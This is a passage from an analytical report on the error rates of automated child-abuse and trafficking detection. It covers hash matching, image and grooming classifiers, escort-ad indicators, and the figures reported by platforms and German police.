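Outside tests give similar results for varied photographs. Roboflow found two false matches in ImageNet, both between pictures of objects on plain backgrounds. Another 593 pairs had identical hashes without being exact duplicates, and Brad Dwyer judged each pair to be altered copies of the same picture. PDQ gives each picture a quality score so that users can exclude pictures with too little detail to compare.

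NeuralHash has more trouble telling faces apart. Among the celebrity portraits, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 cases of different faces with the same NeuralHash, and Apple reproduced their results. These collisions occur because portraits share a composition and so tend to produce the same bit values. For pictures without people, every bit was a 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, but for portraits, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. In effect, NeuralHash distinguished these faces about as well as a random 31-bit hash would.

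The number of cases rose to 270 when the researchers heavily blurred the whole picture. They included blurring because offenders may hide their faces in abuse images. The number fell to six when they blurred only the face, which is closer to what an offender would do. Blurring only the face also made NeuralHash miss more true matches, 77% compared with 65% for unblurred portraits. Apple's full design would probably have missed fewer, since the researchers counted only identical hashes and Apple's documents suggest that the design also accepted close ones.

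All these false matches arose by accident, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that people can also produce them deliberately.

### Classifiers for new material

There is much less published evidence on the errors of classifiers, which assess what a picture shows, than on the errors of hash matching, which only checks whether two pictures are the same.

Even the best-documented figure is second-hand. Wilde reports a false positive rate of 5 to 7% for the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors' research classifiers, which the unit did not use in live cases. The researchers had tuned the classifiers to avoid misses, the greater risk when examining seized evidence, and the classifiers wrongly flagged pictures such as a baby in a nappy. Wilde gives neither the size of the test nor the recall, so readers can't tell how many misses the extra false alarms prevented.

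Such a classifier could still save an examiner a lot of work. If a seized computer holds 100,000 innocent pictures, a classifier with a 6% false positive rate would flag 6,000 of them, and the examiner could set the other 94,000 aside. On an ordinary messaging service, someone who had sent 50 innocent pictures would have about a 95% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors were independent. A provider would have to raise the threshold, and the German results do not show how much abuse material the classifiers would then miss.

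Companies that sell or build classifiers quote much better figures and disclose less about them. The European Commission takes Thorn's 99% precision from a May 2021 company announcement that its software was available through Amazon's cloud marketplace. The Commission says the figure covers known and new material together. Known images may be easier to classify, particularly if the developers trained the classifier on them, so precision on new images could be lower. Thorn says its classifier "can be set to" this precision. Developers can often reach high precision by accepting lower recall, and the Commission doesn't give the recall at that setting.

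The Commission also describes a detector that Discord built with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Discord lets other companies use the detector for free. CLIP learned from images and captions of all kinds, which could help a detector to recognise unfamiliar scenes. The Commission says only that the tool found known and unknown material "with positive results". It gives no error rates, so a company considering the tool cannot work out how many innocent users it would flag.

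Tests of software that estimates age from photographs can easily miss how often it mistakes young adults for children. Suppose the software's estimates scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of three years. It would classify about 37% of 19-year-olds as under 18, but only 1% of 25-year-olds. A test on pictures of adults of all ages would therefore show a low false positive rate. The software would also classify 37% of 17-year-olds as adults, and raising the cut-off to catch more of them would flag still more 19-year-olds.

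Apple's clean result on adult pornography doesn't show how often a classifier would mistake adults for children, because NeuralHash does not estimate age. To test a classifier properly, a developer would need sexual images of people just over 18, with reliable proof of age, and would have to report the error rate on those images separately. An average that includes flowers and landscapes is almost useless for measuring errors on the people whose images the classifier is most likely to flag wrongly.

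### Grooming in text

For grooming, the Commission cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. It pooled the results of earlier studies and reported that machine learning methods can reach 92% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, so this figure is not comparable with Yubo's 87%, which is precision, the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly.

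The Commission does not say what share of the test conversations were grooming, so the 92% accuracy figure is nearly impossible to interpret. If 8% were grooming, a program that flagged nothing would also be 92% accurate. If half were, the figure could describe a classifier that finds 92% of grooming and wrongly flags 8% of innocent chats. On a service where one conversation in a thousand is grooming, only about 1% of that classifier's flags would be correct. Average accuracy is even harder to interpret when the pooled studies have different shares of grooming.

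Another problem is that researchers seldom have access to chats between offenders and real children. Many have relied on a public collection compiled in 2012 for PAN, a computing competition. Its grooming chats came from Perverted-Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. A volunteer who wants to expose an offender has reason to keep him talking and let him incriminate himself, whereas a real child may change the subject, stop replying or not understand what he is asking for. A classifier trained on the volunteers' chats may therefore be worse at recognising grooming in the hesitant or broken-off conversations of real children.

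The innocent chats in the PAN collection came from different websites than the grooming chats, so a classifier can score well partly by learning how people write on each site, much as the German image classifiers seem to have picked up on flowers. On a live service, grooming and innocent chats share slang, layout and topics. The innocent chats that are hardest to classify correctly are those between adults flirting with each other and between teenagers talking about sex with people their own age. If the test set contains few of these, the measured false positive rate will understate the rate for the users most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

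The Commission values text detection because it might catch grooming before a child sends any pictures. Researchers who test a classifier on finished conversations give it the most explicit parts and perhaps the arrangements for a meeting. But to prevent abuse, a moderator needs a flag after the first few messages, when an offender may have written nothing that a friendly stranger wouldn't. A more informative test would reveal each conversation one message at a time and record how early the classifier raised a flag and how many innocent chats it had flagged by then.

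### Known answers and substitute data

Laboratory tests are useful because the researcher knows the right answer for every file. Steinebach could count the cropped copies that PhotoDNA missed because he had made them himself. A platform can check the files its software flags, but it seldom learns which ones the software missed. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, which let McKeown show that PDQ's trouble with mirrored pictures came from the comparison method, not the hash.

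In *PHASER*, McKeown, Aaby and Steyven (2024) found no agreement on how to test perceptual hashes. They also found that earlier test sets ranged from tens of images to tens of thousands. A detector that makes no mistakes on 1,000 innocent pictures could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, which at Microsoft's volume would mean 29 million false flags a year.

Substitute pictures may also behave differently from real abuse images. Dalins and colleagues compared the hashes of abuse images, lawful pornography and everyday photographs, and found that the bits were least evenly balanced for the abuse images. They suggest that pictures of one kind tend to share visual features, as passport photographs do. An innocent picture with a similar composition might therefore match an abuse catalogue more often than tests on general photographs indicate, though the Australian comparison does not show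 how much more often.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to abuse material to help them repeat their tests on it, but had received no positive answer when they submitted their paper. Outsiders could measure false positives without the images, since Apple's test required only innocent photographs and a list of hashes. Sharing such a list could reveal parts of the images, because researchers have partly reconstructed pictures from PhotoDNA hashes. But NCMEC or a platform could run the comparison itself on photographs that independent researchers supplied, and publish the number of false matches, the threshold and the length of the list.

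## Tests of trafficking indicators in escort advertisements

US federal law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud or coercion, or anyone under 18. An escort advertisement rarely shows any of these, whereas a reviewer can usually see whether a flagged picture shows abuse. To test a trafficking detector, researchers therefore have to find out what was happening to the person advertised, and most have had no way to do so.

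### From advertisement to lead

Detection starts with a scraper, a program that copies advertisements from websites and stores them. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023) counted about 141 million advertisements scraped for the studies it reviewed.

Other software then links advertisements that may come from the same source. A shared phone number is the simplest link. Nagpal, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *An Entity Resolution Approach to Isolate Instances of Human Trafficking Online*, also used text, images, times and places to group advertisements that seemed to belong to one person or business. Some tools compare the hotel rooms in the photographs. Newer tools recognise writing style, so they can link advertisements even after the poster changes phone number. *IDTraffickers* (2023) provides 87,500 advertisements for training such software, and *Language Models for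 Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) describes models for the same task.

The software may also rank what it finds by counting indicators or running a trained classifier. *Always lurking* describes the result as a score for a set of advertisements, where a higher score means a greater risk of trafficking. An investigator reads the top of the list and decides whom to pursue, often by texting the advertised number and posing as a client.

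Police use several such tools. Lugo-Graulich (2022), in *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, interviewed 27 investigators and found that they used scrapers such as Spotlight, made by Thorn, the nonprofit that developed the CSAM classifier. The company Uncharted runs TellFinder, which grew out of MEMEX, a US Defense Department project. In Nebraska, HTI Labs at Creighton University runs its own scraper and works with the state's attorney general and the Omaha police. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, designed its Infrared tool for organisations that help survivors. Some outreach groups use scraped contact details to message sex workers.

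### Labels that are guesses

Most trafficking classifiers were trained on labels that people assigned by reading the advertisements. The best-known collection, Trafficking-10k, has 10,265 advertisements from the United States and Canada. Three experts scored them from 0 for "not trafficking" to 6 for "trafficking", without knowing how any case had turned out. A classifier trained on these scores learns what the experts find suspicious. If the experts are wrong to suspect anyone photographed in a hotel room, the classifier will repeat the mistake, and the mistake will count as a correct prediction when the classifier is tested on more of their labels.

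The labels aren't consistent either. Any two experts agreed on 83% of the 1,000 advertisements that all of them scored. But Vajiac, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaShield*, found conflicting labels on 40% of the advertisements whose text was identical to another's. Different pictures may explain some of these conflicts.

For *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking* (2016), a police officer and a trafficking survivor labelled the same 150 advertisements. According to Lugo-Graulich, one marked 38 as trafficking and the other marked 139, and they agreed on only 35 advertisements. If each had chosen that many advertisements at random, they would have agreed on about 43.

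Experts can share a mistaken belief, so better agreement among them would not have guaranteed correct labels. Trafficking-10k was created without consulting survivors or sex workers, who might have questioned some of the experts' assumptions. At least two later studies reused the dataset, along with any errors in its labels.

### What InfoShield finds

InfoShield, developed at Carnegie Mellon and McGill universities, does not need labeled data. Vajiac and colleagues reason that a typical trafficker controls four to six victims and writes their advertisements, so the wording will be similar. The software discards every advertisement that has no near-copy and sorts the rest into rough groups by shared phrases. Within each group, it looks for the most compact way to record the text.

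Suppose fifty advertisements say that someone has "just arrived" in some city and is staying until some day. Storing that sentence once, with gaps for the name, city and day, takes less space than storing it fifty times. InfoShield keeps any template that saves space in this way and treats every advertisement that fits it as suspicious. An investigator can then read one template instead of fifty advertisements.

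The researchers tested it on two labelled collections:

| Test set | Advertisements | Labelled as trafficking | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking-10k | 10,265 | 3,360 | 84.8% | 50.7% |
| Cluster Trafficking | 157,258 | 50,985 | 85.4% | 99.8% |

The second set came from Marinus Analytics, an anti-trafficking technology company, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. The paper attributes the labels to "domain experts" and does not explain how these experts knew which advertisements involved trafficking.

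BigDATAwire reported in 2021 that InfoShield had 85% precision and had not wrongly flagged any advertisements. These claims contradict each other, because at 85% precision about 8,700 of the flags in the Marinus set were wrong according to the experts' labels, counting flagged spam as an error. Route Fifty's *Algorithm Analyzes Escort Ads to Detect Human Trafficking* repeated that the researchers had reported no false positives. The mistake matters to the tool's users because Vajiac and colleagues warn that police lose trust in software that produces false positives and have abandoned earlier tools for that reason.

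Nearly a third of the Marinus advertisements were labeled as trafficking. On a website where one advertisement in a hundred involved trafficking, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%. The trafficking advertisements in the set also seem to have been easy to find, since three general-purpose text-clustering programs that the researchers ran for comparison each found about 99% of them too, though with more false positives.

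McGill University's *Using online ads to spot human trafficking* explains that the advertisements were too sensitive to publish, so the team also tested InfoShield on public Twitter data, where it detected bots well. This result is good evidence that InfoShield can find coordinated posting, but it doesn't show that people who coordinate escort advertisements are coercing anyone.

Most people who reuse wording in their advertisements may not be traffickers, even if most traffickers do it. An escort agency may write all its workers' advertisements, and friends who tour together may share one. InfoShield compares only the text, so the advertisements one woman posts for herself in several cities could form a cluster. Survivors told Lugo-Graulich that people also copy advertisements that bring in business.

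Indicator lists can flag even more people. Ibanez and Gazan looked for seven supposed signs of trafficking, such as frequent travel or a mention of ethnicity, and found at least one in 82% of the escort advertisements for Hawaii on Backpage, then a leading classified site. Even if that 82% included every trafficking advertisement, an investigator who picked one of the flagged advertisements at random would be only 1.2 times as likely to find a trafficking case as one who picked from all the advertisements.

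### Advertisements from cases with known outcomes

Lugo-Graulich and her colleagues read the files of closed police and prosecution cases and judged whether the facts met the federal definition of trafficking, whatever the eventual charge. If a file contained too little evidence, they recorded the outcome as unknown. This gave them 1,263 escort advertisements from cases in California, Georgia, Nebraska and Texas: 964 from trafficking cases, 108 from cases without trafficking and 191 from cases with unknown outcomes. They analysed massage advertisements separately.

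The researchers coded more than 250 features and combined them into 27 indicators. Their main analysis covered 853 advertisements from 75 cases and left out the unknown cases. It used logistic regression, which estimates how much each indicator changes the odds of trafficking when the others stay the same. Six indicators had reliable effects, and two of those were associated with lower odds of trafficking. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

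| Indicator | Trafficking advertisements | Non-trafficking advertisements | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 12.7 (2 to 79) |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6.5 (1.7 to 25) |
| Language suggesting youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 5.8 (1.7 to 20) |
| Assurances of trustworthiness | 25.9% | 18.5% | 5.7 (1.3 to 26) |
| Movement, such as "new in town" | 34.3% | 61.1% | 0.29 (0.1 to 0.8) |
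| Available 24/7 | 10.9% | 15.7% | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.4) |

Many popular indicators did not predict trafficking. Police had regarded rules for screening clients as a sign of a trafficker's control, but these appeared in 35% of both kinds of advertisement. Prices, emojis, advertisements for more than one person and restrictions on clients' ethnicity did not predict trafficking either. Incall and outcall language seemed to, but the result did not hold up under further checks. *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, reports that the police, prosecutors and victim advocates consulted were surprised that so many of their indicators were not predictive.

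A stated age under 23, which investigators had also treated as a warning sign, appeared in 75% of the non-trafficking advertisements and 62.5% of the trafficking ones. On average, the advertisements overstated trafficking victims' ages by 2.7 years and understated other sex workers' ages by about a year. Traffickers have an obvious reason to add years to a child's age, while an adult working for herself may understate hers to attract clients.

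The study and the National Institute of Justice both report that an obscured phone number raised the "likelihood" of trafficking by almost 12 times, but the regression measured odds. About 90% of the advertisements with known outcomes came from trafficking cases, so the probability could not have risen twelvefold. In the raw figures, it was 88% for advertisements with an ordinary phone number and 98% for those with an obscured one. The study's summary also gives the reduction for 24/7 availability as 10%, but in its regression the odds fell by over 90%.

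Outside the sample, even the best indicator, an obscured phone number, would produce mostly false positives. If one advertisement in twenty involved trafficking, about 22% of those with obscured numbers would involve it. An investigator who looked only at advertisements with obscured numbers would also miss four trafficking advertisements out of five. Nobody knows the true share of advertisements that involve trafficking, and the study does not estimate it.

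The result for phone numbers also depends on very few advertisements, since only four of the 108 non-trafficking advertisements had an obscured number. Obscured numbers appeared in 21.5% of the advertisements with unknown outcomes, a slightly higher share than among the trafficking advertisements. If the unknown cases were ordinary sex work, the share for non-trafficking advertisements would rise from 3.7% to 15%, and the indicator would be nearly useless. It would remain useful if they were mostly trafficking that police could not prove, but it is impossible to tell from the case files which is true.

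Obscured phone numbers are least useful as an indicator for minors, the victims police most want to find. They appeared in 11% of advertisements for minors and 24% of those for adults. In massage advertisements, they were about equally common whether or not the case involved trafficking.

The finding about photographs is even weaker. The National Institute of Justice highlights that pictures of people who looked suspiciously young were three to four times as common in non-trafficking cases as in trafficking cases. But the researchers had photographs for only 19 non-trafficking advertisements, and five of those showed someone who looked young. This is a good reason to doubt an investigator who claims to recognise trafficked children from their pictures, but too little evidence to treat a youthful face as a sign that an advertisement does not involve trafficking.

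### What police files can establish

Case files are much better evidence than a stranger's guess, but they cover only the cases that police chose to pursue. Investigators look for language suggesting youth, so advertisements that use it are more likely to end up in a file. Lugo-Graulich therefore advises caution with that indicator. This selection could exaggerate or hide the indicator's link with trafficking, depending on how often police also investigated advertisements that suggested youth but turned out to be harmless.

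The labels apply to whole cases, but people in the same case can be in different situations. In one Texas case, a man took a woman's earnings and was violent towards her. Two other women who worked for him were not trafficked, according to the file. The researchers found 46 advertisements linked to the case but could not tell which belonged to whom. The victim had written some of them herself, and she had worked independently before she met him and again for about nine months between periods with him. A case label does not distinguish her independent work from her exploitation, or either from the other women's work.

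Across all the fieldwork cases, the researchers identified 181 trafficking victims and 41 sex workers who were not trafficked. Some of the 41 were probably in trafficking cases like this one, so the "trafficking" advertisements in the table may include theirs. This would tend to make real differences look smaller.

The market has changed too. Backpage carried 57% of the advertisements in the study, including the massage ones, and US authorities closed it in 2018. Independent sex workers also have reason to hide their phone numbers from scrapers and the police where their work is illegal. If more of them do so, the strongest indicator will weaken. The National Institute of Justice reports that the researchers want others to repeat the work with more data.

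### Leads and their results

Critics of these tools argue that the signs in an advertisement are too weakly linked to coercion. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime lists fear, confinement and little contact with family among the signs of trafficking, and none of these is visible in an advertisement. Researchers instead use signs that are easier to count. Alvari and colleagues treated a link to an outside website as evidence of a more elaborate organisation. Skidmore and colleagues took it as a sign of force when two sex workers' SIM cards had been bought together, although friends might also do this. Coders make other choices themselves, such as how poor someone's English must be to count as suspicious. Some papers nonetheless describe this work in their titles as detecting trafficking.

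Developers reasonably reply that they offer leads and leave the verdict to investigators. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) presents its software as a way to help police set priorities, and states that it is not meant to identify trafficking advertisements directly. Police cannot read millions of advertisements, and already choose among them by instinct or rumour. A tool that was wrong 90% of the time would still be an improvement if officers were wrong 98% of the time.

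This reply is strongest when the evidence of exploitation comes from a source other than the wording of the advertisements. A survivor can give a caseworker the phone numbers and places connected with her exploitation, and Mila's Infrared will search archived advertisements for material that supports her account. The software may return some advertisements that aren't hers, but she can point out the mistakes.

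The argument that the software only suggests leads is weaker for cold searches because, as sex workers told Lugo-Graulich, stings meant to find victims often end in the arrest of people who were not trafficked. It makes little difference to those arrested that the software only suggested their names. Whether a tool is worth using therefore depends on how many victims its leads help, compared with other ways of choosing whom to approach, and on what happens to everyone else the police approach.

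There is little published evidence on either. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* reports that stings against buyers, which police often plan by searching advertisements, have typically found few victims for the number of advertisements searched. Some agencies have stopped running these stings. The stings relied on officers' own red flags, so their poor results don't show that software would do as badly.

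Ashton Kutcher, the actor who co-founded Thorn, gave a far more favourable account in 2017. He said that Thorn's tool had identified over 6,000 trafficking victims in six months, 2,000 of them minors, and had cut investigation time by 60%. His figures do not show how many people police investigated in total, who decided that the 6,000 were victims, or how many of them police would have found anyway.

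A police unit could test the software by mixing its leads in random order with leads from officers' usual searches and hiding the source of each lead from the investigators. Someone outside the police, such as a victim support worker, would then judge each case by the same standard. If 2% of leads from the usual searches and 6% of leads from the software led to a victim, about 370 leads from each source would normally be enough to detect the difference.

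Trafficking convictions would be a poor measure of success. The man in the Texas case pleaded guilty to promoting prostitution, so a count of those convictions would have missed him. Counting everyone whom police call a victim would include people who were not trafficked. The trial should record whether the facts met the legal definition, whether the person accepted help and how many hours the police spent. It should also count arrests of sex workers who were not trafficked, since a tool could find more victims just by sending police to more people.

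## Records from platforms and police on child abuse scanning

Unlike laboratory tests of image detectors, company and police records cover the files people actually send. But they include a mistake only if somebody noticed it and wrote it down, usually because a reviewer rejected a flag, a user complained or the police objected to a report.

Much of the public information about Europe comes from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024. Companies that scanned private messages under the EU's temporary exemption had to report their errors. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo reported, each using its own method. The Commission adopted a standard form only in late November 2024, and none of the five used it.

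### What the companies counted

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that reviewers rejected, out of all flags from hash matching |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, out of appeals |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of items acted on |
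| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | Too little data, according to the company |
| Yubo | 20% (no counts) | 13% (no counts) | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action, out of all grooming flags |

Google's figure, a precision of about 99.5% for 2024, comes closest to what an outsider would want to know because it is based on reviewers' decisions. Reviewers rejected so few matches that the underlying error rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1%, and the improvement since 2023 may be due to chance. The figure covers only hash matching. Google also uses classifiers to find new material. These probably make more mistakes, and the Commission has no error rate for them.

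Yubo's figures concern a much harder task, finding grooming in conversations. If all 3,742 grooming cases it identified in 2024 began as automatic flags, moderators dismissed roughly 560 other flags. But "no action" could mean that a moderator thought the conversation was harmless, or that they found it worrying but lacked enough evidence to suspend anyone.

LinkedIn's 0% error rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In 2024, the company processed more than 24 million images and videos from the EU and identified one as abuse material. Microsoft identified over 26,000 items worldwide that year but considered its data insufficient to calculate an error rate. It reversed its decisions on 34 items without receiving any appeals, so it presumably has another way of discovering mistakes.

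These methods can produce very different error rates from the same data. In a made-up example, a company's software flags 10,000 images. Reviewers reject 300 of them, and the company removes the other 9,700. Users appeal 400 of the removals, and the company restores 20 images. The error rate is 3% by Google's method, 0.2% by Meta's and 5% by LinkedIn's.

The European Commission states that its table reflects only the accuracy of the technology, without human review. That description fits Google and Yubo but can't be right for Meta, because Meta's count excludes flags that its reviewers rejected before any removal. Ranking the companies by these percentages would suggest that Meta is more than four times as accurate as Google, but the figures don't support that conclusion.

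### Appeals

| Company | Appeals in 2023 | Successful | Appeals in 2024 | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 297 | 10 accounts | 216 | 19 accounts |
| Meta | about 254,500 | about 11,600 items | about 76,900 | about 1,800 items |
| Yubo | 1,159 | about 50 accounts | 31 | none |

LinkedIn received one complaint in the two years and Microsoft none.

Meta's users appealed about 5% of removals in 2024 and won about 2.3% of those appeals. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often, Meta would have removed around 35,000 items by mistake, not only the 1,800 identified through appeals. That estimate is probably too high, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But some innocent users will be too embarrassed to appeal, or won't know how. Meta also judges its own appeals, so if it makes the same mistake twice, the removal counts as correct.

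Google reinstated 19 accounts in 2024, although its reviewers had rejected only 10 flags. Some of these cases may date from earlier years, and companies did not tell the Commission why they reinstated accounts. A reviewer may have confirmed a flag and a colleague later disagreed. The 0.54% figure would not include such a mistake.

Appeals to Yubo fell by 97% in a year, while the number of cases it identified fell by less than half. The company may have counted appeals differently, since its 2024 figure covers only complaints about suspensions for child safety.

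### What German police receive

In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC and judged 106,353 of them criminally relevant under German law. The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. The BKA published these figures with Germany's interior ministry and its commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

This share has stayed much the same while the number of reports has more than tripled, from 55,635 in 2020 to 180,287 in 2023, according to a BKA chart. Of the 2023 reports, 89,336 were relevant, just under half, according to a paper of the Bundestag (2025), Germany's parliament. In June 2026, Meister (2026) wrote in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that NCMEC was still sending more than 500 reports a day and that roughly half were not criminally relevant.

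BKA staff decide whether a report concerns a crime, work out which part of Germany it belongs to, look for something to investigate and then pass it to the local police. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times in 2024, or once for every six or seven of the 106,353 relevant reports. Several reports can concern the same user, and Sweden gave the Commission this as one reason for its own gap between reports and investigations. Other reports may not lead to a suspect. Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, said that 75% of leads identify a suspect, but it is unclear which leads he meant, because three-quarters of the relevant reports would be about 80,000, far more than the number of cases forwarded.

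The police also make mistakes. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a notice in which the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, accused a hosting company of spreading child pornography. The notice concerned two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. Nobody at the BKA seems to have watched the videos, and the BKA admitted the error only after a journalist asked.

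Few other countries publish enough data to repeat the German calculation. Irish police judged that 11% of the referrals they received in 2020 were not abuse material. This figure is not directly comparable with the German one, because it counts files that are not abuse material, while the German figure counts reports that involve no crime. Danish police received 10,918 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. In 2022 they opened more cases (2,474) from fewer reports (7,556). One case can cover several reports, so the gap between reports and cases does not measure how many reports were false.

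Even the number of reports is in doubt for some countries. NCMEC counted 235,310 reports concerning Poland in 2022, while the Polish authorities counted 145. The Commission sees such gaps as a sign that national records are incomplete.

### How 0.12% and 48% can both be true

Suppose a seventeen-year-old takes a sexual photograph of herself, only for her own use, and saves it in a private chat. US federal law treats the picture as abuse material, while German law exempts it. Meta removes and reports the picture, then rejects her appeal because it breaks Meta's rules. Meta correctly records no error, and the BKA correctly records a report that involves no crime.

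The two percentages also describe different things. Meta's is a share of the items it acted on across the EU. The BKA's is a share of the reports about Germany that NCMEC forwarded from all companies. Each of the five failures that people call "false positives" affects the two figures differently:

| Failure | In Meta's 0.12%? | In Germany's 48%? |
|---|---|---|
| The software matches an innocent file to a catalogued one | Only if the user appeals and wins | Yes |
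| A person or classifier mislabels a legal file | Only if the user appeals and wins | Yes |
| The file breaks US law or Meta's rules but not German law | No | Yes |
| The file is illegal, but someone else posted it | Hardly ever, since the file stays down | No |
| The report is true but contains too little information | No | Only if police can't tell what it concerns |

The German total of 99,375 reports is not broken down by cause. Google's reviewers reject so few hash matches that wrong matches are unlikely to explain many of these reports. Mislabelled files and differences between legal systems are more plausible explanations.

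Meister nonetheless calls them false reports, as does Donata Vogtschmidt, the member of parliament who asked the government for the figures. Vogtschmidt objects that the reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. That objection fairly describes what happens when a teenager's legal photograph ends up with the police, but the figures don't measure how often the software misidentifies a picture. The Commission's conclusion that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm flagged material doesn't show how often legal pictures are reported, because a reviewer can confirm a flag on a picture that is legal where its owner lives.

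### Hijacked accounts

Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia traced roughly 2,300 referrals to hijacked accounts in 2024. Neither error figure would include these cases, because the companies had no reason to restore the files and the police had strong grounds to classify the reports as criminally relevant. The cases are probably counted among the 52% of German reports that look like successes.

It is hard to say how common hijacked-account cases are. North Rhine-Westphalia has about a fifth of Germany's population. If it received a fifth of the 16,000 cases that the BKA forwarded, the 2,300 cases involving hijacked accounts would make up some 70% of them. That is hard to believe, so the prosecutors and the BKA probably count cases differently. The figure also comes from one prosecutor and covers only one state. Still, 2,300 cases in a year is too many to dismiss, and none of the published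 error rates include them.

To help catch such cases, a company could look for signs that someone had taken over the account, such as a login from a new country shortly before the upload, and include them in its report. That would cost little and would give police a reason to check for a takeover before searching anyone's home.

### "Junk" tips and the law behind them

Some American investigators testified in 2026 that many of the tips they receive from Meta are "junk". Meta replied that federal law drives companies to over-report. "Junk" could cover legal pictures, old memes or true reports with nothing to investigate, and it reflects officers' impressions of their workload rather than a count.

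NCMEC names twelve companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. Meta is not among them, so missing locations are probably not the main problem with its reports.

Meta has a point about the law. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, companies' duty to report has also covered the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. Reporting something harmless in good faith carries no such fine. The earlier formula for choosing a threshold implies that a company should report nearly anything if a false report costs it almost nothing and a missed one could cost it a million dollars.

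The new duties greatly increased reporting. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which calls this a more realistic reflection of how many children traffickers sell online. That may be right, since companies had presumably been seeing cases that they had no duty to report. But the threat of a fine also encourages doubtful reports, and the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each. The duties may also have affected reporting outside the United States. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 32,303 in 2023 to 106,069 in 2024, although the EU had introduced no such duty.

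The law is a weaker excuse for the quality of the reports, because it lets the company decide most of what goes into them. Meta is free to have someone check a file before reporting it, or to explain why its software classified a self-declared adult as a child.

Whether a company employee has viewed a flagged file matters more in the United States than in Europe. American police can generally open a file without a warrant if an employee has already opened it, but courts disagree about files that only software has matched. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Texas allowed police to open files that software had matched without a warrant.

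A company that doesn't review a file before reporting it saves money but gives the police more work. An officer in California may have to apply for a warrant just to discover that the file is a joke. Police could dismiss unreviewed false reports faster than any others if they were allowed to open the files without a warrant.

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. Fight the New Drug's *NCMEC's 2025 Report* (2025), a blog post by an American anti-pornography group, attributes part of the 2024 drop to "bundling", which lets companies combine reports about the same viral item. Without Amazon's 1.1 million reports about AI training data, the 2025 total would have fallen further, to about 20.2 million.

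Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. Only 9% of reports concerned users in the United States, so decisions by a few American companies determine much of the workload of police elsewhere. NCMEC marked about one in 400 reports (more than 53,000) as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The best argument against junk tips is that they make these urgent reports harder to find.

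### Children identified

The case for scanning rests on the children it brings to the attention of the police and the images it takes out of circulation. Records of the children are poor. EU countries told the European Commission that they had identified 22,473 child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of those were in Germany. The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns* (2026), an AFP story, gives the same number for all minors who suffered sexual abuse in Germany that year. The EU total therefore includes children whose cases had nothing to do with the internet, as Germany had warned the Commission. The other EU countries counted 3,129 victims, and some of them also included cases that did not begin online.

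Austria and Denmark come closer to measuring what scanning achieved. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and recorded 6 in 2024 from 18,276 reports. Denmark left out children whom police had identified by other means, and recorded 105 from 10,918 reports. That is about one child for every 3,000 reports in Austria and one for every 100 in Denmark. Offenders in the two countries are unlikely to differ that much, so most of the gap probably comes from how police keep records.

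National counts like these also miss children abroad. Most Lithuanian investigations concern unidentified children, largely in material produced in other countries. If a flag on a user in Vilnius helped police find a child in Brazil, no EU country would count her.

Convictions are no easier to trace. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures covered convictions from NCMEC reports alone. Sweden had 123 in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. The drop may reflect recent cases still in the courts, since Sweden counts only final judgments. Reports can also wait years for action. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to clear low-priority NCMEC reports dating back to 2018. Dividing a year's convictions by the same year's reports is therefore close to meaningless.

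Part of the difficulty is that many police forces don't record what started an investigation. They could solve that by keeping NCMEC's report number in the case file. But even complete records wouldn't always settle whether a flag led police to a child. A flag may add to the evidence against a man whom a neighbour has already reported, in which case police might have found the child anyway. A flag on one old, widely shared picture may also lead to a search that turns up new pictures of a child living in the house. That flag wasn't directly about her, but she might never have been found without it.

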